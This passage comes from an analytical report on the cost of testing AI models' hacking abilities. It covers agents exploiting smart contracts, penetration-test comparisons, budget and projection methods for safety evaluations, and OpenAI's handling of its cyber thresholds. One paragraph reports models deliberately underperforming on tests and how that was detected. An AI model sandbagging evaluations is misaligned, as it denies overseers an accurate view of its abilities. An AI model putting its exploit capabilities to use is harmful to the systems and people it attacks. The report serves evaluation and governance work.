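This result shows that an attack can cover its costs even with a tiny success rate, but two successes are too few to establish that it is reliably profitable. The 95% confidence interval for the cost per flaw runs from about $480 to $14,000. The revenue also depends on timing. One flaw was worth about $2,500 when the agent found it and would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the market held more money. Better filters could make the search cheaper, since most of the spending went on contracts where the agent found nothing.

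Dollar totals can also change much more than success rates. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. If a shorter time limit had cut off those two exploits, the models would have solved 17 of 34 contracts instead of 19, but the total would have fallen to less than $400,000. Cutting off two small exploits instead would have lowered the success rate by the same amount and barely changed the total.

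Successful attacks can differ greatly in value. On one contract, GPT-5 stole $1.12 million while Opus 4.5 stole $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 attacked more places where the same flaw occurred. Both runs would get the same pass-or-fail score. Xiao and colleagues report that simulated revenue doubled about every 1.3 months over a year, but this trend is a weak basis for a forecast because it depends on so few large thefts. They also found that revenue depended mainly on how much money a contract held and had almost no relation to the contract's complexity.

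Bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay people who report flaws, cover a wider range of software. *BountyBench* tested eight agents on 40 known flaws, with up to three attempts at each. An agent had to find a flaw without being told what it was, exploit one from a full description, or repair one. *BountyBench* valued successful finds and repairs at the bounties that companies had actually paid.

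OpenAI's o3 model, run in the company's Codex agent with no limit on steps or tokens, found 12.5% of the flaws and earned $3,720 in bounties. The researchers estimated that running it on the whole set cost at most about $123. In their own agent, they limited the same model to 50 calls and 8,192 tokens of input and output. It found no flaws, earned $0 and cost $368. A buyer who saw only the second result would conclude that the model had no commercial value for finding flaws.

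The limits may not explain the whole difference, because Codex also had better tools for working with code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost as well in the limited agent, earning $1,025 compared with $1,350 in Anthropic's unrestricted Claude Code. But o3 still showed some skill under the tight limits, earning $1,350 when the researchers told it what type of weakness to look for.

Repairing flaws brought in more money than finding them. Codex, running OpenAI's smaller o4-mini model, repaired 90% of the flaws, worth $14,422, for about $21. The $21 leaves out the work of making sure a company would accept the repairs. In CyberChainBench, by contrast, the best agent at exploiting flaws succeeded in 43.7% of cases, and the best at repairing them succeeded in 23.4%. Whether a model looks more valuable to attackers or defenders therefore depends heavily on the software and on how strictly the tester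 checks repairs.

The flaws the eight agents found in BountyBench add up to $9,700 in bounties, but this total counts a flaw again for each additional agent that found it. Counting each flaw once gives $5,825. Neither total measures harm, because a bounty is what a company agreed to pay for a report and may be much less than a criminal could gain from the flaw.

Another way to price the skill is to look at what people are paid for similar work. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. They also ran AI agents on the network, including ARTEMIS, which they built to direct several other agents and check their findings. They counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours of work, to match the human testers.

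Lin and colleagues report that the version of ARTEMIS that outperformed nine of the ten professionals combined several models and cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a human. The $18-an-hour version used only GPT-5 and outperformed five of the professionals, and 45% of its reports were invalid.

The table shows what each valid report cost, counting human testers' time at $60 an hour. The last column assumes two hours of checking for every report, at the same rate.

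| Tester | Valid reports in ten hours | Cost of the testing | Cost per valid report | Cost including checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | $182 | $30 | $250 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 | $590 | $66 | $212 |
| Average human tester | 6.9 of 7.1 | $600 | $87 | $210 |

On these assumptions, the cheapest tester becomes the most expensive once the buyer includes the cost of checking. The table doesn't account for how serious each flaw was, and the $60 hourly rate is based on an average salary and excludes the employer's other costs. At the $2,000 that Lin and colleagues paid each person, a valid human report cost about $290 before checks, so the AI agents would be much better value.

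The test's short length may also have favoured the agents. Lin and colleagues note that most professional penetration tests last one to two weeks. METR (2026) proposes comparing people and AI agents by plotting their scores against spending, and suggests that on most current tasks, agents' gains from further spending shrink sooner than people's. If that is true of penetration testing, an agent could be better value than a human for a day's work but worse value for two weeks' work.

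### When the cost per success misleads

Prices and efficiency change quickly. Irregular warns that a task costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models, in less than six months. (A chart caption in the same study gives 66%.) At constant token prices, an exploit that cost $1,000 at the start would have cost about $300 at the end.

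An attacker may also have better or worse tools than the tester. In the study by Lin and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 53 points in ARTEMIS, 39 in Codex and 19 in CyAgent, an agent that researchers often use for hacking tests. Two other agents refused the task and found nothing, although their models also powered ARTEMIS. Such gaps between agents don't necessarily appear on a benchmark. On a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 49% in ARTEMIS and 46% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Irregular recommends allowing a margin for attackers with better tools, but an amateur who cannot reproduce the tester's setup will pay more than the estimate.

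Active defences can change both the price of a run and its chance of success. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. If they had defended the network as usual, ARTEMIS might have needed more attempts, or one attempt might have led them to close the route. The dollar figures from these studies are therefore better estimates of the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw than of the cost of a complete attack.

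The estimate also depends on when the tester stops each run, so AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at several budgets.

### How a single score can mislead a buyer

A company choosing between two models needs to know how much each would cost to do the same work. Leaderboards often show just one score per model, which can hide a large difference in price or ability.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in the Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026) that the right way to evaluate a model is to plot its score against computation or time. His example is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he says looked little better than GPT-5.4 until one plotted the scores against tokens.

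Suppose an older model solves 50% of a company's tasks using 10 million tokens on each, and a newer one solves 52% using 4 million. A leaderboard would show a gain of two percentage points, but at $1.20 per million tokens, the company's cost per solved task would fall from $24 to about $9. A test with a low token limit could also miss the newer model's ability to solve harder tasks.

Brown has an interest in this argument because OpenAI benefits if buyers think more highly of GPT-5.5, and it sells the tokens that larger budgets use. Evidence from outside the company supports his general point. AISI found that small budgets understate the capability of newer models more than that of older ones, but its evidence does not show how much more GPT-5.5 is worth to a customer.

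Plotting scores against tokens can also mislead buyers if the models' token prices differ. In the example, the newer model would lose its advantage if its tokens cost 2.6 times as much, so buyers should plot scores against dollars. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* also warns that the logarithmic scale common in such charts can hide how steeply costs rise. If AISI's hypothetical model kept improving at the same rate, raising its success rate from 30% to 50% would take about 13 times as many tokens.

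In the abstract of another talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown says he thinks that single scores also hide trends that matter for safety risk. In his lecture slides, he claims that safety tests typically cost less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million running a model. The $100 figure fits AISI's cost for a single run better than its cost for a whole suite. But if a tester did spend only $100 on a task, and all of several dozen runs failed, a success could still cost as little as $33.

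Brown also suggests that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 a year later, a 10,000-fold fall. If the improvement that Xiao and colleagues measured continued, it would cut the number of tokens needed about elevenfold in a year. Even with a large fall in token prices, Brown's figure looks more like an extreme case than a forecast for hacking.

### Do developers charge more for cyber capability?

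If developers charge for cyber capability, a model that can use it freely should cost more than a similar model that cannot. Anthropic's prices allow a fairly direct check, because it sells some of its strongest models in two forms. It offers Mythos models to vetted organisations for security and biology research. Fable models are for general use and have safeguards that block or limit help in risky areas.

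| Model | Who can use it | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Vetted organisations | $25 | $125 |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Vetted organisations | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | General customers | $10 | $50 |
| Mythos 5.1, August 2026 | Vetted organisations | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5.1, August 2026 | General customers | $10 | $50 |
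| Opus 5, August 2026 | General customers | $5 | $25 |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Vetted organisations | $8 | $40 |

The early price of Mythos Preview was five times that of Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model then on general sale. This might suggest a premium for hacking skill. WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access* (2026), a guide from a company that sells access to AI models, reports that participants in Anthropic's restricted programme would pay this price after using up their free credits. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page for Amazon's cloud customers, confirms that the model was available only as a restricted preview, with priority for defensive security work.

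But the premium did not depend on access to the cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available and offered Mythos 5 to its vetted partners. Anthropic charged the same price for both, less than half that of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) also lists identical prices for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Customers paid twice the price of Opus 5 even for the version with safeguards, so they were probably paying extra for the model's general ability.

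Later prices also don't track cyber scores. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 76.3% on a test of multi-step cyberattacks, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Yet the newer model's list price was 20% lower. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic's announcement gives a price only for Mythos 5.2, so it can't be used to extend the direct price comparison between Mythos and Fable to this version.

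The main list prices are also a poor guide to what a long hacking run costs. Anthropic charges a lower rate for stored messages that the model rereads, which make up most of the tokens in such a run. It cut that rate from $1 per million tokens for Mythos 5 to $0.25 for Mythos 5.1 and left the main prices unchanged. Suppose a run of 50 million tokens consists of 47.5 million reread tokens, 2 million tokens of new input that Anthropic stores and 0.5 million tokens of output. Its cost would fall from $97.50 to about $62, a 37% drop that an analyst who looked only at the main prices would miss.

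Anthropic thus appears to control access to cyber capability by choosing its customers, not by charging a separate price for it. Vetted customers must apply for access, and Anthropic by default keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which some companies may not accept. Private discounts, free credits and security products built on the models could also hide a premium for cyber capability. This evidence covers only Anthropic, and other developers may set prices differently.

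Even a clear premium would not show what the capability is worth. Competition can keep the price of a skill well below its value to a buyer, and a price per token does not reflect how many tokens a model needs to find a flaw. When GPT-5 searched the 2,849 smart contracts, OpenAI would have charged the same for the two successful runs if the flaws had been worth $3 million instead of $3,694.

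## How expensive results can be estimated from cheaper tests

Testers can learn how many tokens a model needs to find a flaw only by paying for runs long enough to find it. They can spend less by stopping when further spending looks wasteful, projecting results from shorter runs, choosing which runs to lengthen, or waiting for prices to fall. All of these methods save money by leaving out runs, so they fail when the missing runs would have succeeded.

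### Stopping when more tokens look wasteful

In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular proposed finding the budget with the lowest cost per success. With a very small budget, almost no run succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the budget grows and more runs finish. Eventually it rises again, because in the remaining runs the model has made a fatal mistake or is pursuing an approach that won't work, and extra tokens only prolong them. Both organisations found this pattern on subsets of difficult challenges.

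The budget with the lowest cost per success gives the most successes for the money, but it may not be large enough to show everything the model can do. Suppose a tester makes ten runs at each of ten tasks. On four easy tasks, half the runs succeed after 2 million tokens. On one hard task, a single run succeeds after 40 million. All other runs fail. At the earlier price of $1.20 per million tokens, a cap of 2 million tokens per run gives 20 successes for $240, or $12 per success. A cap of 50 million gives one more success but raises the total to $4,836, or $230 per success. A tester who wanted the lowest cost per success would choose the 2 million cap and report that the model cannot do the hard task.

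Calculating the curve separately for each task helps. For the hard task alone, the cost per success is lowest at 40 million tokens, where it is $480, an amount many criminals could afford. But a tester who raises the budget step by step has no curve until the first success, so they can't tell beforehand whether a success is close.

Another approach is to raise the budget until the success rate stops rising, as McFadyen and colleagues do with their measure of the slope at the cap. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure capability, METR calls the resulting figure the "score at practical plateau" and notes that it is undefined if the curve never flattens. This is a problem for the newest models, which were still improving on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks beyond 100 million tokens.

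A curve can also flatten and then rise again. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who counted only complete attacks would have seen no growth at 20 million and stopped. Counting completed steps would have shown the models making progress. McFadyen and colleagues add that a limit on turns or time may cause a plateau, so a tester should rule those out before concluding that more tokens won't help.

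In July 2026, AISI was working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, the share of tasks it solves in at least two runs, stops rising as the budget grows. Reach is a better measure for this than the average success rate, which can keep rising just because the model becomes more reliable at tasks it can already solve. AISI also reports reach at different budgets to help readers tell a weak model from a test with too small a budget.

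Because reach requires two successes, it can stop rising even when more testing would still find rare successes. A minimum informative budget would also need regular updating, because newer models make use of more tokens.

### Projecting results from shorter runs

A tester could estimate the results of the longest runs from the curve so far instead of paying for those runs. In his Stanford lecture slides, Brown calls for safety tests to "project test-time compute", that is, to estimate what a model could do with far more computation than the tester used. In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026), Tommaso Cerruti argues for this by considering what an attacker could do. An attacker can try many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve an attack and shift spending to the most promising attempts. Heavy spending is rational if the payoff is large enough. Cerruti therefore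 wants anyone making a safety claim to state how much attacker effort it covers.

The simplest projection assumes that each further doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points. In AISI's hypothetical example, which runs from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, that is about 5.4 points. The projected success rate at a budget of *b* tokens is then

*p*(*b*) = 30 + 5.4 × log₂(*b* / 50 million).

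A budget of 200 million tokens is two doublings above 50 million, so the projection is about 41%. At $1.20 per million tokens, 355 runs would cost up to $85,200 with the larger budget and $21,300 with the smaller one. Using the projection instead of running the larger test could therefore save up to $63,900.

However, two points do not determine the shape of a curve. A straight line on a logarithmic scale passes 100% at about 410 billion tokens, so it must stop fitting before then. An S-shaped logistic curve stays between 0% and 100%, and one drawn through the same two points rises faster than the straight line at first. The model might also improve little with more tokens. The table compares these possibilities, and its last row covers Brown's example of a state that spends $10 million.

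| Tokens per run | If the model levels off at 50 million | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 200 million | 30% | 41% | 51% |
| 1 billion | 30% | 53% | 75% |
| 8.3 trillion (about $10 million) | 30% | 123% (impossible) | 99.9% |

A projection to four times the tested budget is uncertain by 20 percentage points, and a projection to a state's budget depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. If both measured points came from the same 100 independent runs, the 95% interval around the straight-line projection of 41% would run from about 28% to 53%.

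Even so, a projection can help a tester decide whether to pay for a longer test. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards for a model that succeeds at least 35% of the time with 200 million tokens. The estimates of 30%, 41% and 51% fall on both sides of that threshold, so the tester should pay for the longer runs. If the threshold were 80%, all three estimates would be well below it, and the tester would have more reason to stop.

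Projection is least useful when no run has succeeded. If a model scores 0% at both 2 million and 50 million tokens, a straight line through those results stays at 0% for every larger budget, whether the model lacks the skill or would first succeed at 60 million. Giving the model hints may help. *Hinted Scaling Laws* reports that accounting for hints improves forecasts of how accurately models will answer benchmark questions. The paper forecasts results for different models, not for different budgets, and only one of its five model families was designed for studying such trends, but the idea could carry over to hacking. If a model exploits a flaw once the tester reveals where it is, the tester knows that finding the flaw is the missing step and can spend more on that step.

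Sudden gains are another problem. A model may be stuck on one step of an attack for millions of tokens, then get past it and finish quickly. Averaging over many tasks of different lengths can hide these jumps, but only up to the length of the longest task. Beyond that point, the suite's curve flattens because there are no harder tasks left, even if the model could do more.

A model may also work differently when it is told its budget. METR compares this to a person who plans differently for a day's work than for a week's, and recommends telling agents their budget, although the size of the effect is unclear. If the effect is large, the first 10 million tokens of a long run will differ from a run limited to 10 million, and a tester who treats the two as equivalent will extrapolate from the wrong curve.

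### How well projections have worked

In July 2026, AISI listed estimating high-budget results from cheaper runs as an open question and was still developing methods for it. Its published results on software tasks allow a rough check of the straight-line method. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. If this means percentage points, the line projects a further gain of almost 7 points on SWE-Bench Pro between 16 million and 30 million tokens. If it means a relative increase, the line projects a gain of up to about 4 points. McFadyen and colleagues measured a gain of 0.3 points. The comparison is imperfect because AISI's figure combines SWE-Bench Pro with TerminalBench, but it shows that a straight-line projection can greatly overestimate gains when the curve flattens.

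Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They collected records of AI agents doing research tasks and tracked each agent's best score so far. They gave forecasters the first 5% to 20% of a run and compared their predictions with what happened later. The forecasters included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and a curve-fitting program.

For single runs, none of these forecasters did better than assuming that the agent would make no more progress. Their errors were 5% to 11% larger, a difference within the margin of error. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol about the task and the agent's settings made its forecasts worse. Progress on these tasks came in steps separated by long flat stretches, and the models often predicted gains that didn't happen.

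Forecasts improved when the models were given several runs of the same task. From the first 20% of each run, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 predicted the median final score with about a third less error than assuming no further progress, although a simple statistical method did equally well. The models were better at ranking tasks by how much improvement was still to come. Their rankings had a correlation of about 0.7 with the true order, compared with 0.54 for the best alternative. GPT-5.6 Sol's correlation rose from 0.42 with two runs to 0.63 with eight.

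The agents in this study were not hacking, and many hacking tasks are scored only as pass or fail, which gives forecasters less information. Still, the results suggest that short runs are more useful for choosing which tasks to give a larger budget than for predicting the result of a long run.

### Choosing which runs to pay for

A tester can start with a cheap screen and give the full test only to models that come near a threshold. At $1.20 per million tokens, a screen of 355 runs capped at 2.5 million tokens each costs at most $1,065, while a full test of the same runs capped at 50 million tokens each costs up to $21,300. A developer that screened ten versions of a model and fully tested three of them would spend up to $74,550, compared with up to $213,000 for fully testing all ten.

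The screen needs a much lower threshold than the full test. For the most capable models, AISI's estimated time horizon was about seven times as long with 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million. If a policy's threshold is eight hours with the larger budget, any model with a horizon above about 70 minutes with the smaller one should get the full test. A prudent tester would set the screen's threshold even lower, because the next model's horizon may grow more than sevenfold with the larger budget.

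Using a screen to drop individual tasks is riskier. Runs end when they succeed, so tasks the model solves quickly are already cheap. Most of the saving would come from abandoning tasks on which every short run fails. If late successes were as common as in AISI's March experiment, a screen at 10 million tokens would wrongly abandon about six tasks in a suite of 71.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence on staged spending from model training. They replayed groups of training runs, in which developers had trained similar models with different settings, and let GPT-5.6 Sol pick the most promising run after a fifth of the budget. For pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, its picks came very close to the best final result, and this approach took about two thirds less computation than finishing every run. In later stages, its picks were no better than continuing whichever run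 was ahead. It also matters less if a developer looking for a good training run misses a few others than if a safety tester misses a dangerous result.

Another way to save money is to stop repeating tasks once the results are precise enough. AISI has released a free tool for this, optstop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains that the tool tracks the range in which the true score probably lies and stops testing when that range is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. It does this for single tasks and for groups of tasks.

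Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 test items and ten attempts per item. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and the scores differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. These were public benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science and writing, not hacking. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a guide to the tool, warns that it may save less on tests with fewer planned attempts, and AISI's hacking suite has only five attempts per task.

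Early stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop by default treats the range of uncertainty as five times wider than it is. When every run fails, the range shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of runs, so the tool needs about five times as many failures before it stops. The lowest score across the nine settings was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately. Testers should also keep easy and hard tasks in separate groups, because successes on the easy tasks can otherwise lift the average above 1% and turn the safeguard off.

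optstop sets the number of attempts but not their length. If every run stops at 2.5 million tokens, optstop may quickly give a precise estimate of a score that is too low. The tool would be most useful for saving money that the tester can spend on longer runs.

Testers can also use fewer tasks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from school and university examinations. It uses the answers of many models to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. An adaptive test then chooses each new question based on the earlier answers of the model being tested, to avoid questions that are far too easy or too hard for it.

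Rivera and colleagues applied this to 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. On several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions gave almost the same ranking of models as the full test, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, and cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The estimated scores had 18% to 34% less error than scores estimated from ten random questions.

Savings this large are unlikely for hacking tests. The benchmarks used short questions and mostly measured whether models refuse harmful requests and give truthful answers. In a hacking suite, the most informative tasks for a strong model are usually the longest ones, which account for most of the cost anyway. The method also needs results from many earlier models, which are little help in estimating the difficulty of a task that no model has solved. Rivera and colleagues note that future models will need fresh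 calibration. If newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, as AISI reports, a model's results on a few tasks are also a weaker guide to the rest.

The same statistics may help detect models that deliberately perform badly, a problem that bigger budgets don't solve. When Rivera and colleagues instructed models to fail only certain kinds of question, a test for unusual patterns of answers detected 90% of the attempts but also falsely flagged 10% of honest ones. The test was weaker against models that did worse on everything, because they look like honest models with less ability. Comparing those models with their own past results on 40 questions caught 84% of them. Models that learn this behaviour in training would probably be harder to catch.

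Finally, a developer could offer prizes to outsiders who solve tasks that its own testers recorded as impossible. It would pay only for successes, and entrants might have better tools, which made a large difference in the university network test. But an unclaimed prize is hard to interpret. If an attempt costs $5,000 and has a 10% chance of winning, a prize below $50,000 will not attract anyone seeking a profit, so the lack of a winner would not be evidence about the model's ability. To interpret the result, organisers would need to record how many people tried and how much they spent. They would also have to give entrants a model without its usual safeguards, which limits who can take part. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of such prizes with in-house testing, so the savings are speculative.

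### Waiting for prices to fall

The cheapest option is to test later. In a talk titled *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Epoch AI researcher Cottier (2025) reported that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. His examples included matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. He was unsure whether the trend would continue.

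More recent figures for hacking are within this range. Xiao and colleagues measured a fall in tokens per smart-contract exploit that would come to about 11-fold a year if it continued. Anthropic's main list prices for its restricted Mythos models fell by 68% between April and November 2026, a rate of about sevenfold a year. If both trends continued, the cost of an exploit would fall about 80-fold a year. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different models and periods, and the first Mythos price may have been unusually high.

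The table shows how long it would take for an attack to become affordable to someone with $100.

| Fall in price per year | From $10,000 to $100 | From $1 million to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 80-fold | 13 months | 25 months |
| 900-fold | 8 months | 16 months |

A tester who spends enough to find the $10,000 attack today therefore gets 8 to 25 months of warning. Software companies can use that time to fix flaws, and developers can prepare safeguards for the cheaper models that will follow. With a limit of $100 per task, the tester would probably discover the attack only when criminals with the same budget could carry it out.

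The warning may be longer if developers restrict the newer models that make the attack cheap, or shorter if a developer releases such a model for anyone to download. Cottier's rates come from benchmarks on which models had already succeeded, so they don't apply to an attack that no model can yet carry out at any price.

Falling prices will not necessarily make thorough testing cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla observes that evaluations are getting cheaper to run, while Cottier expected thorough and timely testing to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. They can both be right, because last year's test gets cheaper while the newest models need longer tasks and larger budgets. METR quotes a similar finding by Gundlach and colleagues, that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time while the best available performance requires more and more spending.

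Whether to wait for prices to fall depends on how much harm the delay could cause. If prices fall ninefold in a year, a suite of billion-token runs that costs $426,000 today would cost about $47,000 next year, a saving of $379,000. If a missed capability adds $5 billion of harm a year, as in an earlier example, the harm would exceed that saving within an hour. Even if the chance of missing one were only 1%, the expected harm would exceed the saving in less than three days. Waiting makes more sense for a model that the developer keeps well contained and doesn't plan to release.

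If token prices fall, testers could also check how far to trust their projections. They could record a forecast for a billion-token run now, pay for the actual run in a year or two if the developer still offers the old model, and measure the error.

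## How developers decided on release when cyber results were uncertain

Developers have to decide whether to release a model while its ability is still uncertain, usually under a policy they wrote themselves, because they can't wait a year or two to see whether a projection was right. OpenAI published its reasoning at several points in 2025 and 2026. It first judged its models to be below its thresholds for hacking, then said it couldn't rule out that one had crossed them, and later declared that one had.

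### What OpenAI's thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for hacking, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI writes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. The framework aims to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A computer worm that caused $10 billion in damage wouldn't be severe by that definition, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

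| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Attack reasonably well-protected targets from start to finish, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically | Secure the model, guard against misuse before outside release, and guard against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

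Under the framework, OpenAI must run automated tests before deploying any model that could plausibly cross a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. This includes every frontier model it plans to release and major changes to an existing one, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If a model reaches a score chosen in advance for a test, it may have crossed the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether it has, or ask for more expensive work such as expert attacks or outside evaluations. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

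OpenAI tells its testers to use the model's strongest settings, the best available scaffold and a version that rarely refuses. It regards any one-time result as a "lower bound" and promises to take that uncertainty into account. But its rules for measuring capability set no minimum number of tokens, attempts or dollars, and no size for the safety margin. Testers could follow them using either 2.5 million or 50 million tokens per run. When AISI raised its budget from the lower figure to the higher, its estimated time horizon for the most capable models rose from two hours to 14.

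The rules imply a testing budget, because tests should approximate what the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get the AI to do. A few runs at $10 each may be enough if that attacker is an amateur, but they fall far short of what a state willing to spend $10 million could achieve. If OpenAI stated the attacker's assumed budget, outsiders could judge whether a test was long enough.

One criterion for tracking a risk is that existing tools could not already produce the same outcome at the same cost. The cyber thresholds do not include cost, so a model that finds a useful flaw for $200 and one that needs $200,000 could both be rated High.

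### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI linked the recent gains to models' ability to work alone for longer. It had trained the newer model to work across millions of tokens by compacting the record of its earlier work, so longer runs may explain some of the difference. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much of the increase came from longer runs and how much from greater skill.

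OpenAI still judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High threshold for cyber capability, but expected a model to cross it soon. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* also places GPT-5.2-Codex below High. By December, however, the company was planning "as though each new model could reach" High.

OpenAI followed that plan when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High. In the system card, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. This decision differs from all three outcomes that the framework lists for the Safety Advisory Group, though the list isn't meant to be complete. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the model as the first that "hits" High. Anyone who read only his post would have thought OpenAI had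 established that the model reached the threshold, when it had applied the High classification as a precaution.

Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for ordinary programming. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, OpenAI did not immediately offer full access through its API, which lets customers run a model automatically and at scale. It also restricted high-risk security work to trusted users and monitored for misuse. The restrictions therefore mainly hindered security staff without approval and businesses that wanted to automate work with the model.

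In April 2026, Anthropic had more direct evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, a preview of its most advanced model. Anthropic reported that the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The model also did much better than Claude Opus 4.6 in AISI's range tests, which allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations, so other companies could not pay to use it to check their own software.

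OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on that range as the first Mythos Preview, yet OpenAI did not class it as Critical. GPT-5.5 also seems to have been more widely available, since Huang and colleagues could run it in Codex to attack copies of smart contracts. The two companies may have judged the same evidence differently, or trusted their safeguards to different degrees. The range is also weak evidence of whether a model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, because that definition concerns well-protected targets and the simulated network had weak defences.

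OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. OpenAI based this judgment on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also assembled a set of 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra gained full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and wrote far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously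 unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI's account gives no limit on tokens, attempts or spending for these tests. This omission hardly matters for the decision about Astra, which was based on successes. It matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical partly because of what Sol failed to do.

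OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and ordinary paying customers and API users were due to get it within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, were to get that access later.

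### What the Astra decision cost

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. A delay of that length would postpone about $74 million in revenue, at the $2.7 million a day assumed earlier for a new model. The real delay is unknown, because OpenAI did not say when it would otherwise have released Astra.

The effects on training are better documented. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The company wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". These measures were also a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so the Critical rating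 accounts for only part of their cost.

Monitoring is a permanent part of the cost, and OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. If that rate applied to a test suite with a $21,300 token bill, monitoring would add about $4,300. The stricter rules also slowed testing. In mid-August, some Astra evaluations already met them, but many of OpenAI's research workloads were on hold until engineers moved them to safer systems. A company that raises its security after a worrying result may have to wait longer for the tests that would confirm that result.

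OpenAI also expected its safeguards to slow or stop some of its users' legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious link to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would stop agencies and businesses from doing some work to fix their own weaknesses.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the rewriting was still under way. The September announcement applied the old definition of Critical, and OpenAI had to work out much of what the level required while preparing the release.

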